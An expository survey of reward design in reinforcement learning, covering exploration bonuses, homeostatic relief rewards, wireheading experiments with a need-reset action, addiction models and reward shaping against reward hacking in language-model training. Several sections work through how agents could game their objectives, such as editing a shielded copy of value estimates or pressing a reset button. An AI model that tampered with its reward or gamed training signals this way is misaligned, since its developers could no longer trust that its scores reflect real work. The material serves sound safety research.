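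Designers often reduce the bonus's weight until the odd behaviour disappears. Forbes, Gupta and Villalobos-Arias (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, object that this may lose the bonus's benefit and still doesn't generally guarantee the right policy. They instead convert the bonus into a form of potential-based shaping. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) treats it as known that exploration bonuses, including RND, alter the optimal policy, and describes a method that automatically reduces the bonus when the agent no longer needs to explore.

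In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) measured how three kinds of bonus affected agents' behaviour in grid games. The bonuses are meant to help agents explore, but all three also altered how the agents played. A policy-preserving correction reduced reward hacking in some scenarios but not all.

That is roughly to be expected, because the guarantee covers only the optimal policy, not the policy a learner reaches. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) makes this point about language models rewarded for varied answers. Its reward shaping preserves the optimal policy, but training may still push the model towards varied answers at the expense of solving the problem. To prevent this, the method caps the bonus and gives it only for correct answers.

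Keeping the bonus away from the policy that the designer will use seems to be the cleaner solution. Gershman describes an example by Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2020) in which one learner seeks out large prediction errors and controls the agent during training, while another learns the task from the same experience and controls the agent at test time. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) uses RND to score states for a tree search.

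*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) evaluates a small language model on five sets of mathematics problems. Adding a novelty bonus directly to the training reward worsened the results. Training separate explorers with an RND bonus gave an average score of 48.93, compared with 45.63 for the standard method and 47.28 for the standard method with four times as many steps. The choice of novelty measure mattered about as much as the use of separate explorers, since explorers that used distance to the nearest earlier answers scored only 47.37.

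### Choosing goals by expected surprise

The bonuses so far supplement a task that someone else has set. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman asks how an agent might choose its own tasks. Each possible goal is a state that pays 1 when the agent is there and 0 otherwise. Gershman's agent picks the goal with the highest *expected prediction error*, the discounted sum of the prediction errors it will make while pursuing that goal. If the value estimates are held fixed, this sum telescopes, as before, to the true value of the agent's policy minus the estimated value of the starting state. An agent that chose goals by value instead would keep picking the nearest one it could reach.

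| Goal and route | True value | Estimate | Expected prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar maze, usual route | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| New maze, short route | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| New maze, long route | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Locked room that looks easy | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Island with no way across | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the new maze, the short route scores 0.2 higher than the long one on either measure, so once the agent has chosen that maze, it pursues it as usual. But the two measures rank the goals differently, and the familiar maze drops from first place to a tie with the unreachable island. If the agent then leaves a maze it has mastered, it is following its rule, so this is not goal drift.

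Keeping the sign of the error also protects the agent from the noisy television problem. If a goal succeeds purely by chance, the good and bad surprises cancel on average once the agent has learned the odds. Rewards for the absolute size of the error don't provide this protection, and they can also draw the agent towards outcomes worse than it expected.

The rule is difficult to apply, however, because the last column requires the true value, and the agent's best guess at the true value is its own estimate. An agent that used only its own estimates would give every goal a score of zero. It needs a second source of information about where its estimates are too low, such as a record of past errors for each kind of goal. Gershman cites an algorithm by Parker and Sheppard (2025) that keeps a running estimate of the expected error for each action. With a record like that, the rule starts to closely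 resemble a signed version of learning progress.

Gershman reports no trained agent and writes that the framework is not yet a fully worked-out algorithm, so we don't yet know whether such an agent would keep widening its range of goals.

### Happiness as prediction error

Ten years earlier, Daswani and Leike's *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* had used prediction errors to define an agent's happiness, setting aside whether the agent experiences anything. It split happiness into *payout*, the reward received minus the reward expected, and *good news*, the change in what the agent expects from the future. A passenger who gets a free drink just as the plane's engines fail has a positive payout but is unhappy overall, because the passenger's expectations of the future fall by more.

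Once an agent knows its world perfectly, its happiness averages zero because good and bad luck cancel out. If an agent has learned the optimal values but still explores, its happiness averages slightly below zero, because its exploratory actions are sometimes worse than the ones its value estimates assume.

Daswani and Leike tested the definition on happiness ratings from 17,658 people who played a gambling game on their phones. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with reported happiness, compared with 0.59 for a model that equated happiness with accumulated reward. Daswani and Leike call the analysis inconclusive.

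### Can the agent fool itself?

If happiness is the gap between outcomes and expectations, an agent could raise it by expecting less. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and the agent fixes every value estimate at −100. Its prediction error is then r − 99 + 100 = r + 1, which is positive at every step even if the agent never receives any reward.

Daswani and Leike reply that such an agent would take no sensible actions. Pessimism also discourages exploration, which can make an agent less happy. In one of their examples, a pessimist stays put, with rewards and happiness of zero. A slightly more optimistic agent accepts one reward of −1, finds a state that gives a reward of 2 per step, and is happy for many steps before it learns to expect those rewards.

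Gershman claims that expected prediction error is hard to game in this way. If the agent made everything rewarding, its estimates would rise to match and the errors would vanish. If it slowed its own learning to keep the errors large, it would lose value.

The first half of the argument depends on timing. If every state suddenly gave a reward of 1, the true value of any state would be 100. The expected prediction error would also be close to 100 until the estimates adjusted, and the telescoping formula assumes that they don't adjust in the meantime. An agent that could raise its rewards again each time the estimates adjusted could keep the true values above them indefinitely. Gershman's agents can't do this only because he limits each goal to a reward of at most 1 in a single state.

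The second half of the claim leaves out a way to raise expected prediction error without losing value. The agent can keep accurate estimates for choosing actions and subtract 100 from a copy that it uses only for scoring. Every goal's expected prediction error then rises by 100, while the agent acts exactly as before. The agent also has to protect the copy from updates, because the ordinary learning rule would otherwise correct it. The claim therefore holds for an agent that can only choose goals and actions, but fails for one that can edit its own estimates.

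Even without that power, an agent following the rule has a reason not to correct estimates that are too high, because learning the truth brings negative errors. Gershman therefore predicts that it will avoid information in such cases. He sees the same pattern in people at risk of Huntington's disease, who tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing.

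## Rewards for relieving a need, and agents that tamper with them

An agent that can alter its own estimates, sensors, needs or reference point can raise its score without achieving anything. One proposed safeguard is a *bounded* reward, whose total can never exceed a fixed amount, so the agent gains little by tampering. Rewards for relieving a need are bounded in this way. In a direct test, the bound removed any reason to abandon the task, but agents with an action that reset their needs still almost never learned it.

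### The same meal at different levels of hunger

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the needs of a living body. Each need has a level, such as blood sugar or temperature, and a *set point*, the level that suits the body best. The *drive* measures how far all the levels together are from their set points:

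D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the level of the first need and h₁* is its set point, while n and m determine how steeply the drive rises. The reward for an event is the fall in drive it causes.

For a single need with n = 2 and m = 1, the drive is the square of the shortage. Suppose an animal is short three units of food and each meal provides one unit.

| Meal | Shortage before | Shortage after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
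|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 4 | +5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 4 | −3 |

The meals are identical, but each one brings less reward, and the reward turns negative when the animal overeats. This is satiation, because the reward depends only on the present shortage.

Relief is a change reward whose level is the negative of the drive, so the telescoping identity applies. In their version of the proof, Keramati and Gutkin show that when the discount factor is below 1 and the path ends at the set point, the behaviour that earns the most relief also minimises the discounted sum of drives.

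An agent therefore can't gain by starving itself to earn more reward from later meals. Suppose a step without food adds one unit of shortage and a step with a meal removes one. Starting from the set point, three steps of fasting and then three meals give rewards of −1, −3, −5, +5, +3 and +1. Alternating between fasting and eating gives −1 and +1 three times. Both sequences add up to zero without discounting, but with γ = 0.99 the long fast is worth −0.19 and the regular meals −0.03.

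The theory also covers behaviour that begins before any need arises. Keramati and Gutkin simulate an experiment in which rats got a cue before each daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature faded. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. The simulated agent likewise learns to warm itself at the cue, because a small deviation from normal temperature prevents a larger one after the injection.

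The shape of the drive also means that a very thirsty animal gets less reward from food. With n = 4 and m = 2, cutting a shortage from 2 to 1 gives a reward of 3 if the other need is at its set point, but only 1.5 if the other need is also 2 short. The same shape makes an agent avoid risk. With the squared drive, overshooting the set point by 1 for certain produces a drive of 1, while an even chance of overshooting by 0 or 2 produces an average drive of 2.

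### When taste misleads

Food takes time to reach the blood, so Keramati and Gutkin suppose that the brain calculates the reward from an estimate of the food's effect, based on taste and smell. The body's internal state changes according to the food's real effect. If the estimate is wrong, maximising reward is no longer the same as keeping the body stable.

They use this to explain why animals like saccharine, which tastes nourishing but contains no calories. In the example above, suppose a mouthful of sweetener tastes like one unit of food but provides none. The first mouthful gives a reward of 5. The animal is still three units short, so the second gives 5 as well, and so on until the animal learns that the taste brings no food. The rewards no longer telescope, and their total is no longer limited, because the agent is rewarded for relief that never happened.

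A variant of the model adds a bonus T to the relief when the food is very palatable. For squared drives and meals of size K, the bonus has the same effect on eating as raising the set point by T/(2K). With T = 2, the five meals in the table give rewards of 7, 5, 3, 1 and −1, so the animal eats four meals when it needed three.

The set point is fixed in this theory. Keramati and Gutkin list this among the assumptions they would like to relax, and suggest that a set point that adapts to experience could explain drug tolerance. An agent with an adaptive set point would habituate to a reward as well as become sated by it.

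### From simple simulations to robots

Later researchers have combined this reward with neural networks. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, list agents that learn from images, agents that control continuous movements, and a continuous-time version by Laurencon and colleagues. In some simulations, agents learned to move their whole bodies as a by-product of regulating their needs, since a hungry agent has to reach food. Yoshida and others have also run the method on real robots. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* uses the method to study eating.

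Dulberg and colleagues gave each need its own learner and let the learners compete over the next action. Yoshida and colleagues report in their review that this made agents more efficient in complex environments. They mention no experiment in which an agent could alter its needs directly.

### Why a bounded reward might be safer

An agent that always gains from having more of something has a reason to go to extremes to get it, while an agent with a need loses that reason once the need is met. If every unit of food were worth 1 with no limit, a store of 1,000 units would be worth 1,000. For the animal above, no amount of food is worth more than 9, and eating too much is worse than eating none.

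Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, argue that safety research on reinforcement learning has neglected homeostasis, bounded objectives and diminishing returns, and built benchmark environments around these themes. Metoyer cites their work for the claim that bounded objectives weaken the incentive for extreme actions. Keramati and Gutkin's simulations give this some support, at least for an agent's own needs. One agent started 30 units from its set point and moved at random until it learned to do better, but in a million trials it never got more than 40 units away.

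A limit on reward doesn't limit effort. Suppose the animal has a 99% chance of meeting its need and could raise that to 99.9% by fencing off every field in the district. If success is worth 9, the extra certainty is worth 0.081, and the animal will build the fence unless the penalty for doing so is greater than that. A designer who bounds the reward therefore also has to make sure that extreme measures carry a penalty, though a small one can deter them.

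### An action that resets the needs

Tampering is a harder test for bounded rewards, because the agent can get the reward without meeting the need. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) traces the word "wireheading" to experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected food. It classes wireheading as a special case of reward hacking and argues that the remedy is to build agents that can't control their own reward signals. Bounding the reward would be a different remedy, since the agent could still tamper but would gain little.

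Metoyer tested it with PPO on two small grid worlds. In DoorKey, the key-and-door task from the novelty comparison, the agent has 640 steps to reach the goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. The agent earns a reward between 1 and 0.1 for success, depending on how quickly it finishes.

The agents also got a reward for relieving three needs, "explore", "grasp" and "open". Each need starts an episode at 0.5 and grows at every step, up to a maximum of 1. A new view lowers "explore" by 0.1, picking up an object clears "grasp", and opening the door clears "open". The drive is the sum of the squares of the three needs, which is 0.75 at the start.

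In the tampering runs, an action that otherwise does nothing set all three needs to zero. Taking it on the first step gives the agent a reward of 0.75. After that, the agent can only regain what it loses as the needs regrow. At a growth rate of 1/160, each need reaches 0.1 after 16 steps, so the agent loses 0.03 in total, which it regains by taking the action again. The rewards telescope as before, so an episode can never bring more than 0.75 in relief, however often the agent takes the action. The noisy television also let agents produce their own reward, but it had no such cap.

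Reaching the goal is worth more than that. The shortest solution in DoorKey typically takes 17 steps. An agent that presses once and then walks straight to the goal gets 0.75 plus about 0.82 for the goal after discounting, minus a little for regrowth, while an agent that never reaches the goal gets at most 0.75.

| Task and growth rate | Advantage normalisation | Solved with reset | Solved without reset | Solved with task reward only |
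|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor, 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The task-only column contains three sets of runs because the growth rate doesn't affect agents without needs. An action's *advantage* is how much better things went after it than the agent expected. With normalisation, PPO rescales the advantages in each small batch to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

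Across the four DoorKey settings, agents with the reset solved 2 of 80 runs, while agents without it solved 71 of 80. In the first row, the relief signal helps a good deal when the agent has to earn relief, but is worse than having no relief signal when the agent can get relief without earning it.

### Satisfied and nearly random

The trained DoorKey agents pressed the button on a minority of steps. At the slower growth rate, they pressed it on 6% of steps with normalisation and 10% without; at the faster rate, the figures were 27% and 19%. A policy that picks at random among the seven actions would press it on 14% of steps.

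Their other actions were almost as random. *Entropy* measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and its maximum for seven actions is 1.946. The median entropy at the end of training was between 1.84 and 1.94 in the four settings with the reset, compared with 0.07 to 1.14 without it. The agents picked up the key in most episodes, opened the door in about one in six, and usually ran out of time. Their needs stayed low throughout, and the trained policies collected 93–96% of the possible relief when replayed.

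Metoyer calls this a failure of the learner because the reward favours a policy that solves the task. After the experiments, Metoyer searched 200 layouts of each grid for the shortest solutions and calculated what they would have earned. At the growth rates used in the tampering runs, every layout had a solution worth at least 1.46, almost twice the cap. Since no failed episode can earn more than the cap, the best policy for each layout must solve it. The best of the solutions Metoyer compared pressed the button once or twice, as did the exact optimum on a smaller grid.

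Those calculations assume that the agent can see the whole grid, whereas the trained agents saw only a 7×7 patch. The limited view probably doesn't explain their shortfall. At a growth rate of 1/160 with normalisation, agents without the reset had the same view and learned to finish in about 20 steps. An agent with the reset could have followed the same policy and ignored the button, and the goal alone would have been worth about 0.80.

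Metoyer suggests that PPO didn't find such a policy because random behaviour already collects nearly all the relief. Metoyer didn't measure a random policy, but the formula gives a good estimate of what one would earn. A random policy first presses the button after about seven steps and keeps the needs low from then on. At the slower growth rate, it would earn about 0.70 out of 0.75, much the same as the trained agents did.

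The reset also shrinks the rewards that guided the other agents. Picking up the key for the first time normally earns 0.25, because it clears a need of 0.5. Seven steps after a press, the need is only about 0.04, so picking up the key earns 0.002. In a separate comparison, Metoyer found that agents whose needs regrew learned no faster than agents whose needs didn't. Metoyer concluded that the relief signal had helped mainly by rewarding the key and the door once each.

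Losing the hints can't be the whole explanation, since agents with no relief signal still solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Metoyer also suggests that frequent small rewards for pressing outweigh the rare reward for the goal when PPO normalises each batch. The agents found the goal early, after a median of about 27,000 of their 2 million training steps. But of the 77 that found it and still failed, only 7 had partly learned the task before getting worse. Metoyer didn't test this explanation, and turning normalisation off doesn't settle it, because agents then failed at DoorKey even without a relief signal.

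### Putting a price on the reset

Metoyer also charged agents for each press, at the slower growth rate and with normalisation on.

| Cost per press | Solved | Median share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

On the smaller grid, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty for pressing exceeds 0.0114. Metoyer expected PPO to be slower to respond and predicted that only 3 of 20 runs would succeed at a penalty of 0.1. All 20 did, although 7 agents still pressed at least once per episode on average. The agents learned more slowly than those in runs without a button.

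The total penalty for random pressing may explain the jump better than the optimal policy's threshold does. Over a long episode, a random policy's discounted penalties add up to about 14 times the penalty for one press. At 0.01 per press, the total is 0.14, so random pressing still leaves most of the 0.70 in relief. At 0.1, the total is 1.4, twice what the relief is worth, so the agent has a strong reason to stop behaving at random. If this explanation is right, a designer needs to base the penalty on what random exploration can earn, and that penalty may be well above what would deter a perfect planner. Metoyer tested no penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so we don't know exactly where the jump happens.

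### Farming without the reset

Agents can also exploit rewards for relief through ordinary actions. In DoorKey, an agent can drop the key and pick it up again each time the "grasp" need regrows. Without the reset and with normalisation on, the number of agents that ended up farming the key this way rose with the need's growth rate, from none of 20 at 1/160 to 4 at 1/60, 9 at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30.

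The farming agents lost more relief than they gained, because picking up the key does nothing for the other two needs, which rose almost to their maximum. At a growth rate of 1/20, their undiscounted relief totalled between −1.27 and −1.54 per episode. Farming was therefore another learning failure, unlike the bicycle's circling, which came from a reward that ignored losses.

Metoyer suspected that agents settled into farming the key before they had ever found the goal. If so, starting some of them in the goal room early in training should have reduced farming, but 10 of 20 still farmed, compared with 9 of 20 without the head start. At a growth rate of 1/40 and across three reward sizes, turning off normalisation cut the number of agents that farmed from 27 of 60 to none. In KeyCorridor, agents picked up the key repeatedly early in training, and then almost all of them stopped.

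One comparison does favour bounded rewards. With normalisation off, Metoyer gave agents a fixed bonus for each event, with no cap and no penalty for regrowth. All 20 agents farmed the bonus, making about 297 pick-ups per episode, whereas none of the agents with the capped reward did so under the same setting.

### One learner and a missing comparison

The collapse with the reset is far too large to be chance, but it's less clear how general it is. The study has one author, who used one learning algorithm on two small tasks, and nearly all the runs shared the same settings apart from normalisation. One of those settings controls how strongly PPO favours random behaviour, which could easily matter because the failing agents keep acting randomly.

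Metoyer registered predictions before most of the experiments and reports that 9 of 23 hypotheses failed. Metoyer self-reported when the predictions were locked, and the optimality checks on the full-sized grids came after all the results had been collected. The program that detected events also missed door openings during each training environment's first episode, and Metoyer can't say how that affected learning.

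The main gap is that every run with the reset rewarded relief and none used a state reward, so we can't tell whether rewarding change contributed to the collapse.

The choice of state reward for that comparison would matter. A reward of 0.75 − D at every step would make abandoning the task optimal, because an agent that kept its needs at zero until time ran out would earn about 75, and the goal is worth at most 1. A penalty of 0.01 × D per step would be a fairer match. The telescoping identity implies that this penalty ranks policies as relief does, except that relief puts extra weight on the final drive. Random pressing would keep the penalty close to zero too, so I would guess that PPO fails there as well.

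### Does habituation protect against tampering?

Suppose an honest agent's signal is 1 at every step, and tampering with the sensor would raise the signal to 10. The discount factor is 0.99, and the reference point starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards the signal after each reward.

| Reward | Honest signal of 1 | Tampered signal of 10 | Gain from tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No habituation | 100 | 1,000 | 900 |
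| Habituation | 9.2 | 91.7 | 83 |
| Habituation, with the reference point reset to 0 at every step | 100 | 1,000 | 900 |
| No habituation, signal capped at 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Habituation shrinks both returns by the same factor κ, so tampering still returns ten times as much as honesty, but the absolute gain is smaller. If tampering also brings a one-off penalty of 200 that comes from outside the channel and doesn't habituate, only the ordinary agent tampers.

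A designer could get exactly the same protection by multiplying the ordinary reward by 0.092. Both methods also shrink the incentive to do the job. An honest agent that must give up 50 in reward at the start will do so for a return of 100, but not for 9.2. Scaling the reward back up to fix this also restores the incentive to tamper.

The protection also depends on the signal having a ceiling. If the agent can raise the reading by 1 at every step indefinitely, the reference point settles 10 behind the reading, and the agent receives a steady reward of 10 per step. Habituation then gives the agent a reason to keep raising the reading.

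Capping the signal works better in this example, because the agent already earns the maximum without tampering. If it earned only 0.5 per step, it would still gain 50 by tampering.

If the agent can reset its own reference point, habituation offers no protection. For an agent that has fully habituated to a signal of 1, resetting the reference point to 0 once gives a return of 9.2. Resetting it every tenth step raises the return to about 66, even though nothing outside the agent has changed. An agent that could push the reference point down to −100 would receive a reward of at least 100 per step even with a signal of zero, so it would have little incentive to raise the signal.

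This reset is more dangerous than the one in Metoyer's experiments, where the agent gains reward for clearing its needs and loses it as they regrow, so the total stays under 0.75. With a reference point, each good outcome lowers the rewards that follow. Resetting the reference point removes that reduction, so the agent can collect the higher rewards again.

The effect of tampering also depends on where in the calculation the agent interferes, because habituation can shrink only what enters before the reference point is subtracted. An agent that writes 10 directly into the final reward, after the subtraction, collects the full 1,000.

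### Addicted Snake agents

A well-known model of drug addiction has the same structure. Redish (2004) proposed that drugs such as cocaine add directly to the brain's prediction error, so learning to expect the drug cannot cancel the error. If a drug always leaves an error of at least 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, every dose raises the estimated value by at least 0.1, and the estimate keeps rising.

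*Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018) starts from this model, but its experiment uses ordinary rewards without habituation. Q-learning agents play Snake on an 8×8 board, where the snake grows as it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. A healthy seed gives a reward of 20 and adds one cell to the snake. A "drug" gives k times that reward but adds u cells, which makes the rest of the game harder.

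They define addiction as taking the drug for its immediate reward when doing so lowers the total. They show that this must happen if (k − 1)/γ exceeds 60, the number of free cells at the start, and u exceeds k. With their discount factor of 0.9, k would have to be above 55. Such a drug would add more than 55 cells to a snake that starts with 4, on a board of 64.

The strongest drug Behzadan and colleagues tested had k = 6 and u = 8. They write that it meets both conditions, but (6 − 1)/0.9 is only 5.6. Since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, the agents could still have become addicted. In the tests, agents trained with either of two drugs ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant.

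These agents scored worse than agents trained with a dummy drug that gave no reward and added no length. But the dummy made the game easier, because a snake that ran into it by accident didn't grow. The lower scores could therefore be due to longer snakes as much as to any craving. The agents weren't tampering with their reward, since the drug's reward was part of the score they were trained to maximise.

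## Saturating rewards in language-model training

Flattening a reward near its maximum does not reliably stop a language model from exploiting it. In the most direct tests so far, flattening mostly delayed the exploitation, sometimes for the whole training run. A separate kind of saturation occurs when the training signal runs out because the model has already solved its training problems. The two interact because a popular training method partly undoes the flattening.

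### Flattening a reward model's scores

When no program can check an answer, developers often train a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. It gives each answer a score with no upper limit, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to raise that score. If this training goes far enough, it tends to produce *reward hacking*, in which the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Asked to compare the prices of a Caribbean holiday and a trip to Las Vegas, one model trained this way wrote at length about beaches and snorkelling but gave no prices.

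That example comes from Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, who transform the score before the learner uses it:

reward = σ(score − reference score), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The reference score is the score of an answer that the model gave to the same question before reinforcement learning began. The sigmoid function σ is steepest when the two scores are equal, where the reward is 0.5, and it flattens as the reward approaches 1. The reward is also the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person would prefer the new answer over the reference answer. Fu and colleagues call the method Preference as Reward (PAR). Its reference answers come from a frozen copy of the model, so the reference point never moves and the reward saturates without habituating.

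They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO and compared several ways of treating the score. DeepSeek-V3, a larger language model, judged the trained models' answers against those of the starting model. The win rates below adjust for answer length.

| Treatment of the score | Win rate after one pass through the data |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10% |
| Subtract the running mean, divide by the running spread | 0.03% |
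| Clip to within one spread of the running mean | 0.00% |
| Rescale between the running minimum and maximum | 66.98% |
| Sigmoid of the difference from reference answers (PAR) | 70.81% |

The second and third rows matter most for habituation. Both methods measure the score against a level that follows the model's recent scores, and neither prevented the collapse. Subtracting a running mean lowers every answer's score by the same amount, so the best-scoring exploit stays the best. Clipping limits the reward, but the limit rises with the mean, so the model can keep gaining by raising its scores. The method that uses a running minimum and maximum also has moving reference points, yet it did well for one pass. Its win rate fell during a second pass, while PAR's held up.

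Fu and colleagues also tested the components separately. Lowering a fixed ceiling on the raw score reduced reward hacking, as did increasing the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Centring the score on the reference answers also helped, both for the sigmoid and for a similar curve, presumably because the centred score starts near zero, where these curves are steepest.

Another capped curve, σ(3(x − 3)), where x is the difference from the reference score, did much worse. At x = 0 its slope is about 1/700 of PAR's, so the model learned slowly at first. Reward hacking followed later in training, probably because the curve is steepest at x = 3, where it gives the largest incentive to raise the score, and the reward model's scores stop tracking quality well before that point. Fu and colleagues found that the estimated chance of being preferred matched the judge's verdicts up to about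 0.8, which corresponds to x = 1.4. At x = 3 the estimate is 0.95.

### What flattening does to preferences

The sigmoid always increases, so it preserves the ranking of answers to the same question. An exploit that gets the highest score before the transformation still gets the highest score after it. The sigmoid's flattening matters when the learner has to weigh one outcome against another.

Suppose a model can adopt one of two writing styles. The first scores 10 on half of all questions and −2 on the rest, measured from the reference, while the second always scores 3. On average score, the first style wins by 4 to 3. After the sigmoid, its rewards are almost 1 and 0.12, which average 0.56, and the steady style earns 0.95. The ranking has reversed. (A model that could tell the two sorts of question apart would simply use the better style for each.)

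Below the reference, the sigmoid curves the other way, so it encourages a model to take risks when it is doing badly and to avoid them when it is doing well. For example, a style that scores −10 or 2 with equal chances averages −4, which is worse than a steady −3. After the sigmoid, however, the gamble averages 0.44 and the steady style gets only 0.05.

The sigmoid also changes the score's weight relative to the other terms in the reward, as habituation did when only one of two goods faded. Fu and colleagues' PPO training deducts 0.005 from the reward for each unit by which the log-probability of an answer exceeds its log-probability under the starting model. A rise in the sigmoid reward from 0.5 to 1 can offset the penalty on 100 such units, whereas a rise of 10 in the raw score can offset the penalty on 2,000. Part of PAR's benefit may come from this penalty keeping the model closer to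 its starting point.

### Flattening one reward among several

Developers often add up several scores, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. A very helpful answer can then make up for being dangerous. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow a remedy from economics. The Inada conditions describe a person for whom the first piece of bread is worth a great deal and each further piece is worth less. In the version that did best in their validation tests, a harmlessness score r becomes

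ln(r + 1) if r is above 0, and 2r if it is below

while the helpfulness score stays as it is. Suppose one answer scores 3 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.8 and 1. The plain sums are 2 and 1.8, so the first answer wins. After the transformation the totals are 1 and 1.49, and the second wins. Unlike the sigmoid, this curve never favours a gamble. It is neutral towards risk as long as all the possible scores are below 0, and it penalises risk otherwise. It also has no ceiling, although it becomes very flat.

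Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with the transformed reward and with the plain sum, then used a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to compare the answers. The table also shows results from using only one half of the transformation. All win rates are against the plain sum and exclude ties.

| Harmlessness reward | Win rate, harmlessness | Win rate, helpfulness |
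|---|---|---|
| Flattened above 0, doubled below | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Flattened above 0 only | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Doubled below 0 only | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The full transformation made the model less harmful without making it less helpful, though more than half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties. The flattening seems to have contributed little. Doubling the penalty was enough to improve both measures, while flattening alone severely reduced helpfulness because the model began to evade questions. This is odd because flattening reduces the reward for making a harmless answer even more harmless, which should leave more room for helpfulness. The result may reflect how unpredictable such training runs are, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues report some sensitivity to the settings.

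The sample answers do show the kind of behaviour that flattening is meant to discourage. When asked for hot dog toppings, the model trained on the plain sum of rewards suggested none, but wished the user a great day and said it was not a doctor. Such disclaimers raise the harmlessness score of an answer that was already harmless. The model trained on the transformed reward suggested onions and garlic powder.

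### When every answer gets the same score

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, so the reward there is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A popular method for such tasks is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). The model answers the same problem several times, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group spread

The spread is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The learner makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) points out that the group mean is the model's current success rate on that problem. If the success rate in the group is p, a correct answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p).

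| Success rate in the group | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Correct answer, without dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | −0.33 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | −3 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | – | 0 |

In the last row, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the problem. (The spread is also zero, and the learner adds a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The model also learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong.

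These uniform groups are common. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time gets all eight attempts right in 43% of groups, and one that solves it 99% of the time does so in 92%. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) notes that uniform groups become more frequent as training progresses, and that the model has already used the computation to generate their answers. *TSPO* (2026) counted them while training a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching, with five attempts per question. At least 40% of groups were entirely wrong throughout training. The share of entirely correct groups grew, mostly replacing the mixed groups that provide the training signal.

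The simplest remedy is to drop uniform groups and fill the batch with others. The uniform groups then no longer dilute the update, but the model still learns nothing from the problems it has solved. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that this also leaves a distortion in the remaining groups. Suppose the model solves a hard problem 10% of the time. Among groups of eight with at least one success, the average success rate is about 18%, so the baseline is too high and correct answers are rewarded too little. On easy problems, the baseline is too low and wrong answers are penalized too little.

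Another change is to stop dividing by the spread. This doesn't restore the learning signal from a solved problem either, because that signal is zero with or without the division, but it does change how much other problems influence training. In large groups, the division multiplies a problem's influence by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a success rate of 0.5, 3.3 at 0.9 and 10 at 0.99. With the division, the learner in effect maximises 2·arcsin(√p) instead of p, so raising one problem's success rate from 0.9 to 1 increases the objective about three times as much as raising another's from 0.5 to 0.6. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, train without the division but don't compare the two versions.

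### Learning from solved problems

More ambitious remedies are meant to put some wrong answers back into the group. Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Too Correct to Learn*, generate half of each group normally. For the other half, the model begins normally, then picks each next word at random, with equal chance, from the most likely ones. This produces less familiar solutions, some of them wrong. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way on MATH, a set of competition problems. It scored 41.7% on AIME25, a harder competition, compared with 26.6% for GRPO.

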